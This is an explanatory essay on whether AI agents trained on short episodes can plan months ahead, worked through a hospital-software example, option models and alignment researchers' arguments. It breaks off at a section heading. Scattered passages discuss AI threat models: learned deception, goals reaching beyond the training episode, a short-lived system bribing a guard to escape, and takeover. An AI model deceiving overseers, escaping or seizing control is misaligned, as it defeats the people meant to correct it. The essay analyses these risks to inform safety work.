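# Planning in abstract steps: can a system trained on short episodes plan months ahead?

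## Short training episodes and what a plan's length is measured in

Planning means choosing actions by first working out what they will lead to. Developers train many AI systems on short tasks, in which the system works for minutes or hours, receives a score and starts afresh. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a system can also plan months ahead. Suppose a software company gives an AI agent six months to build a shift-scheduling program for hospitals and bring it into use. The agent trained only on tasks that lasted a day. It writes a six-line plan, with one line for each month: interview the nurses who draw up the rosters, hire a team, build a prototype, try it in one hospital, fix the faults, release the program. It is unclear how much we can infer about the quality of that plan from the agent's training on day-long tasks, partly because "length" has several meanings here.

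### Steps, depth and horizons

An *episode* is one stretch of training interaction, and only outcomes within it can affect how training updates the system. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and reward. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes episodes as repeated trials that each end with a reset to a standard starting point. The company's agent had one-day episodes.

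A *primitive step* is the smallest unit of action in a task, like a motor command, a keystroke or, for this agent, a tool call such as running a program or sending an email. An *abstract step*, such as "hire a team", is a unit in a plan that stands for many primitive steps. Sutton and colleagues illustrate the range of step sizes with a traveller who decides whether to make a journey, then whether to fly or drive, then how to get a taxi, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift the telephone to the ear. *Temporal abstraction* means representing actions and their results over stretches longer than one primitive step. The standard formal version of an abstract step is an *option*, which specifies where the step can start, how to act during it and when it ends. For example, opening a door can start only where there is a door, consists of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning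 it, and ends when the door is open. Similarly, "hire a team" can start once there is a budget and ends when the last engineer has signed.

*Planning depth* is the number of steps a planner looks ahead, counted in whatever steps it uses. The *wall-clock horizon* is the time a plan covers, which equals the planning depth multiplied by the average duration of a step. If the agent makes one tool call a minute around the clock, it makes about 259,000 in six months. A *flat planner*, which uses only one size of step, would need a planning depth of about 259,000 to cover that time if each step were a tool call, while the agent's own plan has a depth of six.

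Research on learned planners often gives horizons in primitive steps, so the time a plan covers depends on how long each step lasts. One set of experiments in *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses PushT, a simulated task in which the system pushes a T-shaped block and each step lasts a tenth of a second. A fifty-step plan would cover five seconds in PushT, but more than four years if each step lasted a month.

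| Planner | Duration of a step | Planning depth | Wall-clock horizon | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital agent, monthly steps | 1 month | 6 | 6 months | 1 day |
| Flat planner, one tool call a minute | 1 minute | 1,440 | 1 day | 1 day |
| PushT planner, 50-step setting | 0.1 seconds | 50 | 5 seconds | about 12.5 seconds |

A system's *goal horizon* is how far in the future its intended outcomes lie. It can be longer than the plan, as when a system wants nurses to be better rested in five years but plans only the first six months. It can also be much shorter. If a manager will mark a six-month plan this evening and the system wants only a good mark, its goal horizon is one day.

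In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running language-model agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. They use "time horizon" for how long a task an agent can complete at a fixed success rate, measured by the time a human would need. Neither number measures how far ahead the agent planned, since an agent might finish a two-day job by reacting sensibly to whatever comes next.

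### The short-episode argument

The *short-episode argument* is the claim that a system trained only on episodes of length L will not plan competently much beyond L. It runs as follows:

1. Training rewards only what happens within an episode.
2. Training therefore does not select for skill at planning beyond the end of an episode.
3. The system therefore lacks that skill.

For the hospital agent, L is one day, so by this argument its six-month plan will be poor. If the argument is sound, developers can limit how far ahead a system plans by keeping its training episodes short. *The Scale Problem in AI*, a LessWrong essay, points out that many existential risks from AI probably require long-term planning, so this limit would be a useful safeguard. Advanced deception, for instance, requires foreseeing how others will later see one's behaviour.

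The step from the first line to the second is weaker than it looks. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a developer who wants a model to maximize a company's profit over the next year. Waiting a year before each reward would take too long, so the developer may instead reward behaviour that seems likely to pay off later. The manager who marks the six-month plan this evening is doing the same. The manager gives the mark during the episode, although the events it concerns happen outside it, so training selects for plans that look good over six months, at least to the manager. Carlsmith expects such judgements to be noisier than rewards based on the actual consequences.

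Temporal abstraction gives a reason to doubt the last inference, from the second line to the third. Even if no reward ever depended on anything later than the same evening, the agent still had to plan its days. It had to put half a dozen steps in a workable order, notice when one depended on another, and drop work that led nowhere. That skill need not depend on how long a step lasts. If the agent has a single procedure for ordering steps, and it works for steps that take months as well as hours, then training on hours has already produced the skill needed for the six-month plan.

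The formal theory gives this some support. Sutton and colleagues defined options so that planning methods could use them interchangeably with primitive actions. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of learning with abstract steps, that a sequence of hundreds of primitive steps may shrink to a handful of decisions. A planner also makes fewer predictions over the same period, so less error builds up. But they warn that dividing a task into steps that don't suit it can slow learning or lead to worse behaviour. Months may be the wrong units for the hospital project, and the agent would need some way to find that out.

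The attack has a larger gap. To put "hire a team" before "build a prototype", the agent needs a *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows from an action in a given situation. For this plan, the model has to predict a month at a time. *The Scale Problem in AI* places the difficulty in prediction more than in reward. A model trained on recordings of a given length will struggle with whatever takes longer to unfold. Clips of 15 seconds can teach it how objects collide, but probably not how people organize in long-term politics. One commenter on the essay treats how far ahead the planner looks and how far ahead the model is accurate as mostly independent settings. On that view, anyone can make a planner look six months ahead, but if its model is accurate for only a day, the plan will probably be bad.

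An agent trained on short episodes may be able to order abstract steps and still not know what a month of hiring leads to. Results from PushT and two other simulated tasks are consistent with a weaker version of this concern. With distances counted in primitive steps, the best training horizon generally grew with the distance to the goal, although an exact match was not always best.

### Ability and motive

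The points above concern whether the system can plan that far ahead. Whether it cares about outcomes that far off is a separate question. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time, because a model with that goal might do just as well within the ten minutes. He compares this with human evolution, which has run for only a few billion years yet produced some people who try to influence events trillions of years away.

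A model that wants gold coins forever may have no idea how to get any next month. Conversely, the hospital agent that works for its evening mark might write an excellent six-month plan without caring whether any hospital ever uses the program. Evidence about either a system's goals or its planning ability therefore does not settle the other. Long-term goals and planning ability may still increase together. Carlsmith suspects that training on longer episodes makes goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, partly because the model becomes used to reasoning about long-term consequences and learns to predict them better. The rest of the discussion covers only planning ability.

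### How long is a language model's episode?

The hospital agent's "one day" sounds exact. For an agent built on a language model, it hides at least two quantities.

Such a model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Carlsmith warns against treating each token as an episode, because training also pushes the model to use its computation in ways that help with later tokens. An episode could instead be a whole document, which a person can read in an hour. But the document may be a biography that covers eighty years, and predicting its later chapters well requires some grasp of how events tend to follow one another over decades. The model constantly receives information about eighty-year periods during pretraining, although it is never rewarded for anything that happens eighty years later.

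Reinforcement learning usually comes later and does run for a limited time, but the length of an episode is still open to interpretation. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a language-model agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, so they stopped attempts at a time limit, for example two hours, and raised the limit in stages. Even a shortened attempt was longer than the text the model could take in at once, so they cut it into overlapping pieces, scored the pieces with a second model and updated the agent on them. The episode length could therefore mean the more than 12 hours a full attempt can take, the two hours before the cutoff, or the length of one piece. Chen and colleagues define an episode as one complete attempt that ends in success, failure or a time-out, so under their definition it would be the two hours.

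The short-episode argument depends on how far ahead an action's consequences can affect training. Carlsmith calls this span the "incentivized episode", which is what "episode" means here. He contrasts it with the "intuitive episode", a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess, that developers have chosen to call an episode. The two can differ in length. In one of his examples, an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call a day an episode. Under a simple form of reinforcement learning (policy gradients), agents learn to take the point, as one would expect if the episode really ends at midnight. But in experiments by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith reports, another standard method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time. Developers would therefore have to examine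 their training algorithm before they could say that an agent's episodes lasted a day. The only firm limit is the length of the whole training run, because a run from January to July cannot penalize a model for ignoring effects that come after July.

For a robot that learns only from its own recordings, the period over which outcomes affect training is about as long as the period its data describe, so one letter, L, can stand for both. For the hospital agent, outcomes may affect training over a day, while the data describe decades. The premises about reward depend on the period over which outcomes affect training, but the agent's ability to predict the result of a month's hiring depends at least as much on the period its data describe.

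### Where knowledge of a month-long step could come from

A system could learn what a long step leads to in four ways: from long experience, by chaining short predictions, from descriptions written by others, or by reapplying a learned way of abstracting.

The most direct way for an agent to learn how month-long steps end is to carry them out. By assumption, its training included no steps that long, but it might have kept records of its work since then, or its developers might lengthen the episodes in stages, as Liu and colleagues did on a scale of hours. Many trials can run side by side, but outside a simulator a month-long trial takes a month.

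Chaining doesn't require long episodes. The agent predicts the state of the project tomorrow, uses that prediction to predict the day after, and continues for thirty days. *The Scale Problem in AI* gives the example of a train ride, where anyone who knows that passengers move with their vehicle can extrapolate to a journey of any length. The method is sound as long as the one-day model includes everything that matters over a month. But some things are hidden from the model, and others change too little in a day for it to learn them. During the hospital trial, the nurses' irritation with the prototype might be too slight to notice on any given day and still make the project fail by the fourth week.

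Other people have run hospital trials and written about them. The same essay explains that GPT-3, an early large language model, was fairly good at long-timescale problems because it had learned from human descriptions, which compress events and pick out the factors that matter over the period they describe. Commenters on the essay add that a system can learn about political change from a history book, without years of personal experience, and that written records preserve rare events such as market crashes. One of them also notes that book learning has limits, since generals who had studied every earlier war still got the next one wrong in new ways.

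Reapplying a learned way of abstracting is the most speculative source. In training, the agent may have learned to group tool calls into tasks and tasks into a day's work. Grouping days into weeks and weeks into months might be the same operation repeated. In *Skipper*, van Seijen and Laroche describe an agent that draws a simplified graph of each unfamiliar task, with a few checkpoints and longer moves between them, and plans on that graph. Its skill at making these graphs carries over to new tasks. However, the graphs can be wrong, and the designers had to add a technique to stop the agent from planning routes to checkpoints that do not exist.

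*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reapplication. Its system learns to predict the results of its actions from images, on up to four levels, and every level is trained the same way. Each step above the first level covers two steps at the level below (a *stride* of two), so a fourth-level step covers eight first-level steps. At that rate, five further levels would turn a one-day step into a 32-day step. But each level learned its predictions from recorded clips, and each clip had to fit inside one episode. On PushT, where episodes are short, the four-level version saw only 14% of the training transitions that the single-level version saw, and planning got worse from three levels upward. The hospital agent's recordings stop after one day, so it would have to build its weekly and monthly levels without ever having seen a complete step of that size.

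## What alignment researchers have argued

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about how much it matters for planning if an agent has never seen a complete month-long step. They have argued mostly in essays and comment threads, many written when GPT-3 was a leading model, and have relied more on thought experiments than on data.

### What a short recording leaves out

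The main argument for a limit, from *The Scale Problem in AI*, is that a model trained on short recordings predicts poorly beyond their length when something important is hidden. With people, this includes motives that may not show today but will affect what they do next month. The essay imagines a system trained on fifteen-minute stretches. It would learn what alarms or reassures people and how to avoid obvious lies, but it could not foresee what conditions would lead people to conspire against it. Likewise, the hospital agent might write an email that gets a head nurse to agree to an interview, but fail to predict that nurses who have been through two failed software projects will go back to paper by the third week.

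One commenter replied that even a very short-lived system has reasons to learn about long periods. Suppose a system exists for only fifteen minutes and wants a guard to let it out. Whether the guard takes a bribe may depend on his plan to quit within three months, so a system that understands careers will do better in those fifteen minutes. The essay's author agreed that some such incentive exists, but thought it applies only to factors that visibly vary within an episode.

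That restriction may be too strict, because episodes differ from one another. If the hospital agent's one-day episodes came from many projects at different stages, morale would be high in some and low in others. The agent could learn how a demoralized team behaves without ever seeing morale fall. It would have more trouble learning which decisions, weeks earlier, had caused the fall.

Reading about other projects only partly solves this. Another forum essay points out that language models learn mostly from correlations, while children also learn about causes by acting on the world. An agent that has read hundreds of project reports may find that projects with an early hospital trial usually succeed. The early trials may have caused the success, or well-run projects may reach the trial stage sooner. The agent needs to know which before it moves its own trial earlier. The essay also treats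 evolution as a sign that general long-range planning is hard to acquire. Few species plan more than a few days ahead, and the apparent exceptions, such as beavers' dams and squirrels' food stores, look like specialized instincts. This is weak evidence about a system trained on text, because animals can't learn from written accounts of how others planned.

Long plans also run into more rare events. A commenter on *The Scale Problem in AI* argued that anyone who runs a company for years has to cope with recessions and market shifts, while a short episode hardly ever fails because of one. If a hospital has a budget freeze once every two years on average, the chance that one starts on a given day is about 1 in 730, but the chance that at least one starts during a six-month project is about 22%. An agent trained on single days could ignore budget freezes with almost no penalty, so its six-month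 plan might not allow for one.

The reply was that people are bad at rare events too, while a model can at least learn about them from written records. The commenter conceded much of this and restated the worry as one about events too infrequent in the training data for the agent to judge their odds well. That problem has less to do with episode length than it first seems. Ten thousand one-day episodes add up to 27 years, and about fourteen of them would contain the start of a budget freeze, so the agent could form a rough idea of how often freezes happen. But it would never see the aftermath, such as which projects recovered and which earlier decisions had helped them.

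### Chaos and the cost of long training

Even long records are of little use if the world is unpredictable. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term from long-term AI systems by how people can judge their work. A short-term system produces something people can evaluate on its own merits, like a program or a bridge design, while a long-term system chooses a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. They accept for the sake of argument that developers will manage to build long-term systems, but argue that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns on long-term tasks. Predicting events further ahead takes more skill, but many real systems are chaotic, and beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb.

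They therefore doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who became chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and men who became doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much.

The test scores show that companies don't pick their leaders mainly by cognitive ability, which may be better evidence about companies than about planning. More importantly, the argument from chaos limits how far an AI planner could surpass people but doesn't show that one couldn't equal them. If the hospital agent planned six months ahead as well as a competent project manager, that would be enough to contradict the short-episode argument, and nothing in Barak and Edelman's reasoning rules it out. Chaos also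 affects every planner, whatever the length of its training episodes.

Cost might keep training episodes short. Barak and Edelman note that short-term goals suit current training methods because developers can grade the results. One commenter on their essay worried that this would not last, because companies will build systems for whatever horizon is feasible, and that horizon may keep growing. Someone replied that the growth might stop because, at longer horizons, the training signal weakens, data become scarcer and developers need more special tricks. If costs rise quickly enough while returns diminish, the most economical horizon could stay far below what a takeover would require, possibly for a long time.

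This is a reason to expect short episodes, but not short plans. The commenter who raised the worry also proposed that researchers choose a task with a long horizon and try to solve it using only systems trained over a shorter one. The proposal was a safety measure, since such systems might be useful without acquiring long-term goals. But every success would also be a counterexample to the short-episode argument, because it would show that short training can produce competence over a longer period.

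### A week of training and goals for next year

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has used episode length in an argument about motives. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Speaking only for himself in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he explained why he does not expect catastrophic misalignment by default. He agreed that developers could easily train a system to be deceptive by accident, but he did not expect them to run reinforcement learning on year-long attempts. He estimated "a week or a month at most".

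The summary that Wiblin, the interviewer, published with the episode gives a shorter figure, saying that developers are running reinforcement learning "over a week at most" for now. The summary presents as current practice what was a tentative forecast in the transcript. The conversation took place on December 4, 2025, and Play Podcasts lists the episode under June 2, 2026, so the description was about six months old when listeners first heard it.

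Shah argues that a system trained on week-long episodes, for example, would probably come to want a high score by the end of the week and learn to seize any chance of getting one. Taking over the world is a poor way to get a high score that soon, so he thinks a system would need goals with a much longer horizon before it had a motive to try. Deception learned on short tasks might still generalize to long ones, and he does not think any argument rules this out. He considers it plausible, but not what one should predict by default.

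Shah's claim is therefore about how far ahead a system's goals extend. He does not say that a system trained on week-long episodes would be unable to plan a year ahead, and his concession about deception is consistent with behaviour that extends beyond the training period.

Carlsmith agrees that training applies no direct pressure towards goals beyond the episode, and points out that this is as true of month-long episodes as of five-minute ones. He still suspects that longer episodes make such goals more likely, partly because of a hazy intuition that he admits he cannot justify.

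The strength of Shah's inference depends on what the developers reward during the week. The inference is natural if the score measures how many software tests pass by Friday. It is weaker if a reviewer scores the week's work by its likely effect on next year's profit, as in Carlsmith's example. Carlsmith notes that the reviewer's judgement, not the length of the episode, then limits how far ahead training directs a model's thinking. Such training could produce a system that pursues next year's profit, or one that tries to impress reviewers. Either system would have practised making year-long plans, but nobody would have checked how those plans turned out.

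Carlsmith thinks it plausible that developers will pursue long-term goals with agents built from trained models, without training the whole agent on whether it achieves those goals. The length of the longest episode used to train the component models would then be a poor guide to how far ahead the whole agent plans.

### Billions of small decisions or a few large ones

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, doubts that longer tasks are reliably harder for AI systems. People usually expect them to be harder because a single reward at the end has to guide more decisions. Theorists often measure this difficulty as *regret*, the gap between what a learner earned and what the best possible strategy would have earned. That gap can grow with the number of decisions. But regret does not measure how well the best strategy itself does, and Gwern argues that extra time can make success easier.

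A chess grandmaster may lose a game with only seconds per move but win it with hours to think. In business, managers can also use time to correct their mistakes. An AI manager that hires the wrong engineer can notice the mistake, dismiss the engineer and hire someone better. The hospital agent could therefore be good at "hire a team" without being especially good at judging individual candidates, as long as it notices a bad hire before the budget runs out.

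A task's length may also matter little when early choices don't affect later ones. Gwern expects that learning to play a thousand games of tic-tac-toe in a row, with only a total score at the end, would not be much harder than learning to play one. He also cites OpenAI Five, a system for the video game *Dota 2* that seemed to foresee events well beyond its training horizon.

Gwern's best-known example in this debate is an AI chief executive that steers a company for years by email but could not fetch a visitor a cup of coffee. This gap could exist even if running a company is not inherently easier, because people have written perhaps billions of words about executives' decisions, whereas nobody can write down the low-level physics of carrying a cup. Gwern asks whether running a company consists of billions of small decisions that all matter, or amounts to something like one round of rock-paper-scissors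 a year with a billion dollars at stake. In the second case, a one-year plan has a planning depth of one.

Measurements now offer some support for part of this picture. METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do, reported that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. The horizon for visual computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceive images poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes, so a short physical task can evidently be harder for a model than a much longer one on a computer.

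However, a model that fails at making coffee may also be bad at running companies, and the comparison with rock-paper-scissors leaves out a large part of an executive's job. An executive has to work out what the options are and what each would lead to a year later, whereas the rules of rock-paper-scissors list every move and its result. Describing the year as a single decision reduces the planning depth but makes the world model's prediction harder.

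### From 100 days to 10,000

Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo debated how planning skill might carry over from short periods to long ones. Ngo expected developers to train systems to reason well on tasks with quick feedback and then use them on tasks with slow feedback. Christiano listed several ways a system that plans well over 100 days might also plan well over 10,000 days (about 27 years).

A system trained on short episodes could plan months ahead by applying a short-term predictor repeatedly, as in the chained one-day predictions described earlier. It could also start by gathering money and other flexible resources, and leave the remaining decisions for later. The hospital agent, for example, could first secure a budget and the head nurse's goodwill, which would both be useful whatever happens in month five.

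A system could also deduce a plan from facts it already has. If ethics approval takes eight weeks and the hospital trial cannot start without it, a trial in month four requires an application by early month two. The system can work this out in seconds without ever having waited eight weeks.

Christiano's remaining suggestion is to reapply a learned way of abstracting, using the procedure that built weeks out of days to build months and years. He compares this to working on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the duration by the same factor. A jump from 100 days to 10,000 looks huge when counted in days, but on this scale it is more like practising on the numbers 1 to 10 and then meeting 11, 12 and 13.

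Christiano also argued that training on progressively longer tasks selects for ways of reasoning that carry over to longer periods. If developers train a system on tasks of three seconds, then thirty seconds, then five minutes and so on, each extension removes some of the methods that fail to carry over. But this removes only methods that fail within the trained range, so a method that works up to a day and breaks down at a month would survive if training stopped at a day. Christiano described generalization from shorter to longer periods as a wide-open empirical question.

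Ngo objected that a longer version of a task is often a different task. For example, increasing someone's knowledge within ten minutes means telling them things, but doing so over a year might mean carrying out original research. Christiano agreed about very short periods, saying that maximizing one's wealth over 100 minutes has little to do with maximizing it over a year, but he added that the 100-minute task is nearly useless. He thought that useful tasks already involve preparing for the future and acquiring flexible influence, so tasks long enough to be useful would also resemble still longer ones.

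If that is right, practice carries over well once episodes exceed some threshold length, and it matters a great deal whether one day is long enough. It may be for programming, since a day of programming includes plans, dead ends and revisions, much as a month does. A day may be too short for learning to manage people, because it can pass without anyone resigning or losing patience.

In a later discussion of time horizons, another commenter questioned whether long tasks require any long-range skill. A person completes a long project through a series of short tasks, and deciding what to do next is itself a short task. An agent that could do everything that takes less than a day, including choosing the next day's work, might therefore need no other skill to complete a long project. The reply was that an agent may be able to carry out every part of a project and still not know which parts are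 needed.

A thought experiment from a related thread helps locate the disagreement. An unlimited supply of people can work on the project, but each for only T hours, and the question is how small T can be before the project fails. With good notes, a hundred programmers might be able to build the hospital software in turn, but the nurses might lose trust if they had a new project manager every morning.

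### What has to stay the same

Christiano's suggestion about repeated abstraction challenges the short-episode argument most directly. He observed that training on timescales from one second to one month already spans six orders of magnitude, and reaching two years takes only about one more. The hospital agent would have to extrapolate further relative to its training. Its tool calls last a minute and its episodes a day, a ratio of 1,440, or about 3.2 orders of magnitude. Going from a day to six months adds another 2.3, which is more than two-thirds of the range it trained on.

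The extrapolation works only if the agent's way of grouping steps doesn't depend on anything specific to short steps. The rule "finish a task before starting another that needs its result" applies equally to steps that take hours and steps that take months. A rule such as "the step is over when the tests pass" works for an afternoon of programming, but the agent can't run a test to find out whether the nurses now trust it.

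The agent must also keep track of the facts that affect the outcome. The state of the code may be enough to predict how an hour of programming will go, but the result of a month's hiring depends on the company's reputation, rival offers and what former employees tell their friends. An agent that already tracks these things from day to day can summarize them over a month, but one that doesn't cannot recover them by regrouping its tool calls.

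Each longer step must be about as reliable as the shorter steps that make it up. If each step of a six-step plan succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds 74% of the time, whether its steps last an hour or a month. But a month-long step does not become 95% reliable just because the planner treats it as one unit. If it consists of thirty days that each go well 98% of the time, and one bad day ruins the month, it succeeds only 55% of the time. A plan of six such months succeeds less than 3% of the time. The agent therefore has to fix most bad days before the month is over, which is why Gwern's point about repairing mistakes matters.

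The agent also needs some way to find out when its abstractions are wrong. During training, it could group hours into a day's work and see by evening whether the grouping had helped. Nothing in its episodes could correct a bad grouping of weeks. Suppose it has 10,000 days of round-the-clock recordings and someone divides them into non-overlapping steps of different lengths:

| Length of step | Complete examples in 10,000 one-day episodes | Complete examples in one unbroken record |
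|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14,400,000 | 14,400,000 |
| 1 hour | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 week | 0 | about 1,430 |
| 1 month | 0 | about 330 |

Even 27 unbroken years contain only about 330 months, so an agent with very long episodes would also have to learn from shorter steps or from other people's experience. Christiano thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. An agent could learn from these examples how other people's long steps turned out without going through a year-long episode, but it would still have to judge whether its situation resembled theirs.

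A tenfold increase in task length need not be equally hard at every length. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, a LessWrong post, reports an argument that difficulty varies much more among short tasks than among long ones. Going from one month to ten would then require less new skill than going from one minute to ten. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, similarly expects that developers will train mostly on shorter tasks and that a bit of further training on longer ones will be enough. If so, the hospital agent's remaining 2.3 orders of magnitude could be easier than the 3.2 it has already covered. However, these are predictions about generalization, and they assume that the missing information about long steps is either unimportant or available elsewhere.

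The large differences that METR found between domains suggest that an agent's planning procedure could carry over from days to months in one kind of work and fail in another. "Build a prototype" is mostly software work that the agent has practised and can check as it goes, but "Try it in one hospital" depends on people whose reactions may take weeks to appear.

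## What the mathematics of planning shows

Planning theorists have exact answers to some questions that alignment researchers argue about, such as how much work abstract steps save and when short predictions can be chained into a reliable long one. These answers depend on stated assumptions, several of which may not hold for a hospital project.

### Options and their models

Sutton and colleagues start from a *Markov decision process*. At each primitive step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every extra step before it arrives, so later rewards count for less.

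To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of the option's results as well as the option itself. One half of the model is the reward to expect along the way if option o starts in state s:

$$r_s^o = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k\right]$$

Here k is the number of primitive steps that the option lasts, which may differ from one occasion to the next. The other half describes where the option ends:

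$$p_{ss'}^o = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, P(s', k)$$

P(s′, k) is the probability that the option ends in state s′ after exactly k steps. A likely end state that takes many steps to reach therefore gets a low number, just as an unlikely one does.

For simplicity, suppose from now on that each of the hospital agent's primitive steps lasts an hour and that a month has 160 working hours (four weeks of five eight-hour days). With γ at 0.99 per hour, a reward 160 hours away is discounted to about 0.20 of its value. If "hire a team" always takes a month and succeeds 80% of the time, its model multiplies each outcome's probability by that discount, which gives 0.16 for the state "team hired" and 0.04 for "no team".

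The value of a state is the most reward, after discounting, that the agent can expect from there on. Sutton and colleagues compute it with a version of the Bellman equation, the central equation of reinforcement learning, in which options take the place of single actions:

$$V(s) = \max_{o}\left[\, r_s^o + \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}^o \, V(s')\right]$$

The value of a state is what the best available option earns while it runs, plus the discounted value of the state where it ends. Suppose a project with a team is worth 100 points, a project without one is worth 30, and a month of recruiting subtracts 5. If the discounted probabilities of ending with and without a team are 0.16 and 0.04, starting to hire is worth −5 + 0.16 × 100 + 0.04 × 30, or 12.2 points. The agent does the same calculation for "build a prototype alone" and picks the option with the higher result.

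The equation has the same form whether an option lasts an hour or a month, so one planning procedure works for both. If the option models are correct, the plan will achieve the value the agent computed for it. It may still be worse than the best plan in primitive steps, because the agent considered only the options it had.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrate the saving on a small grid of four rooms connected by hallways. The agent can plan with single moves, or with options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. Accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per round of calculation with single moves, but covered all four rooms in two rounds with the options. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent also needed single moves, because the exit options alone could not reach it. A plan made only of month-long steps could similarly miss an opportunity that lasts a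 week.

In these planning examples, the researchers gave the agent an accurate model of every option. The theory therefore doesn't explain how the agent could get the right numbers for a month of hiring.

### How much searching abstract steps save

Six months contain 960 working hours. If the agent has five choices in every hour, a flat planner that compares whole sequences faces 5^960 of them, a number with 672 digits. Now suppose the agent plans on four levels, again with five choices for each step:

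| What the agent plans | Steps in the plan | Sequences to compare | Such plans in six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The months of the project | 6 | 15,625 | 1 | 15,625 |
| The weeks of a month | 4 | 625 | 6 | 3,750 |
| The days of a week | 5 | 3,125 | 24 | 75,000 |
| The hours of a day | 8 | 390,625 | 120 | 46,875,000 |

To start work, the agent needs only four plans: one for the six months, one for the weeks of the first month, one for the days of the first week and one for the hours of the first day. To make them, it compares 410,000 sequences. If it planned every hour of the project in advance, it would compare about 47 million, nearly all of them for the hours within days.

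Richard Korf analysed this kind of saving in 1987, as did Craig Knoblock in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991). Montgomery and Durfee's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (1993) summarizes their results as showing that abstraction can reduce search from exponential to linear. Doubling the length of a plan then roughly doubles the work, whereas in a flat search it squares the number of sequences.

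This holds only if the number of levels grows with the length of the plan. If the agent plans a year with the month as its largest step, it has to compare 244 million sequences just to order the twelve months. If it adds a level of half-years, the entire year takes about 94 million comparisons, twice as many as six months did. An agent that could use only the step sizes from its training would lose the advantage of abstraction as its plans grew longer. Christiano's log-scale argument, in which the agent keeps forming larger steps, therefore matters for how much computation planning takes as well as for prediction.

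Flat planning can also take far fewer than 5^960 evaluations. Many sequences lead to the same state, so a planner can store one value per state instead of comparing whole sequences. With 10,000 possible states and predictable results, it would need 960 × 10,000 × 5 = 48 million evaluations, about as many as the full four-level plan. A hospital project has far more than 10,000 states, because every combination of staff, code and opinions counts as a separate one. Abstraction probably keeps a large advantage there, but how large depends on the problem.

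Independence between the parts matters too. Bacchus and Yang (1994) point out in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that a planner has to solve interacting subproblems together. If the agent cannot choose Tuesday's hours without also choosing Wednesday's, it has to search all 16 hours at once, which is about 153 billion sequences, compared with 781,250 for two separate days.

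### What could make a monthly prediction reliable

Suppose the agent forecasts its project with 960 hourly predictions, each right 99% of the time, and one error spoils the whole forecast. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99^960, or about 0.006%. If it makes six monthly predictions instead, each right 90% of the time, the chance is 53%.

This argument for abstract steps depends on where the 90% comes from. If the agent gets its monthly prediction by chaining 160 hourly ones, that prediction is right only 20% of the time, and the chance that all six monthly predictions are right falls back to 0.00006. For chaining to reach 90% for a month, each hourly prediction would have to be right 99.93% of the time.

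A monthly prediction can be easier because it leaves out more detail. The agent needs to predict whether it will have a team by the end of the month, and it can get that right even if it wrongly predicts the outcomes of hundreds of phone calls to candidates.

Abstract steps leave out detail, which can make their results look random even in an environment where nothing is random. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a system that compresses sequences of primitive steps into a limited set of codes. Different situations can end up with the same code, so the planner averages over many sampled outcomes to reduce the problem. For the hospital agent, "team hired" would cover both teams that work well together and teams that do not, and its monthly model could at best give the probability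 of each.

Correcting errors along the way can also make a long step predictable. In the four-room grid, a third of all moves go in the wrong direction. Each exit option still has only two likely end states from inside a room, because it keeps steering towards one of the room's two exits. A forecast of the agent's exact position would soon be useless, but a forecast of which exit it reaches could be quite good.

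A simple model shows how much repair can contribute. Suppose that, as in the first calculation, a project on track has a 1% chance of going off track in any hour, but that the agent now has a 9% chance per hour of getting it back on track. After a month, the probability that the project is on track is 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 90%, almost regardless of whether it was on track at the start.

The agent could learn these rates from a one-day episode, which would include projects going off track and about half of the problems disappearing within eight hours. Chaining the hourly probabilities would then give the correct 90% for the month. The agent would have to carry the probabilities forward rather than just the most likely outcome for each hour, because that outcome is always "no change".

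Like the budget freezes, however, failures that nobody can repair are rare on any one day, but the chance of at least one grows over six months. The 90% is therefore plausible for steps whose problems the agent can notice and fix, such as programming, but harder to justify when the agent may permanently lose someone's trust by making a mistake.

### Why abstract steps do not weaken a discount

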